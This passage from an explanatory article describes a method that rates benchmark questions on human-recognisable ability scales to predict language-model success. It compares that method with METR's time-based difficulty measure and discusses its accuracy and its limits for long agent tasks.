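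Each question thus has a list of values, like N(X) in Bieger and colleagues' definition. The researchers estimated the level a model could handle on each scale by comparing its results at different levels. Suppose a question demands level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in chemistry. A model that can handle level 4 in reasoning but only level 3 in chemistry will probably fail, and the tester can tell that chemistry is the likely reason. Two tasks that each take a person an hour might demand different levels of these abilities, but METR's method would treat them as equally difficult.

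The researchers tested 15 language models and trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. Microsoft, which took part in the research, reports that the predictions were about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which would be 80 per cent for a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions based on the ratings were also more accurate than predictions based on the text of the questions.

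The scales describe abilities that people recognize, so a model may fail for a reason that none of them covers. A language model that rates questions on these scales may also misjudge the ones that other language models get wrong, so a tester should compare some of its ratings with those of human experts.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and 2026 models solve many of the benchmarks from that time. But the method doesn't depend on those questions, because a tester can rate harder ones on the same scales and keep the results comparable. METR, by contrast, has to time people on every new task or estimate how long they would need.

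Almost all of the rated items are questions with a written answer. An agent that works for hours in a container also has to deal with delayed observations, limited memory and actions it can't undo. To rate such tests, researchers would need scales for the environment as well as the question, and a way to rate long tasks whose steps share the same limited time or money.
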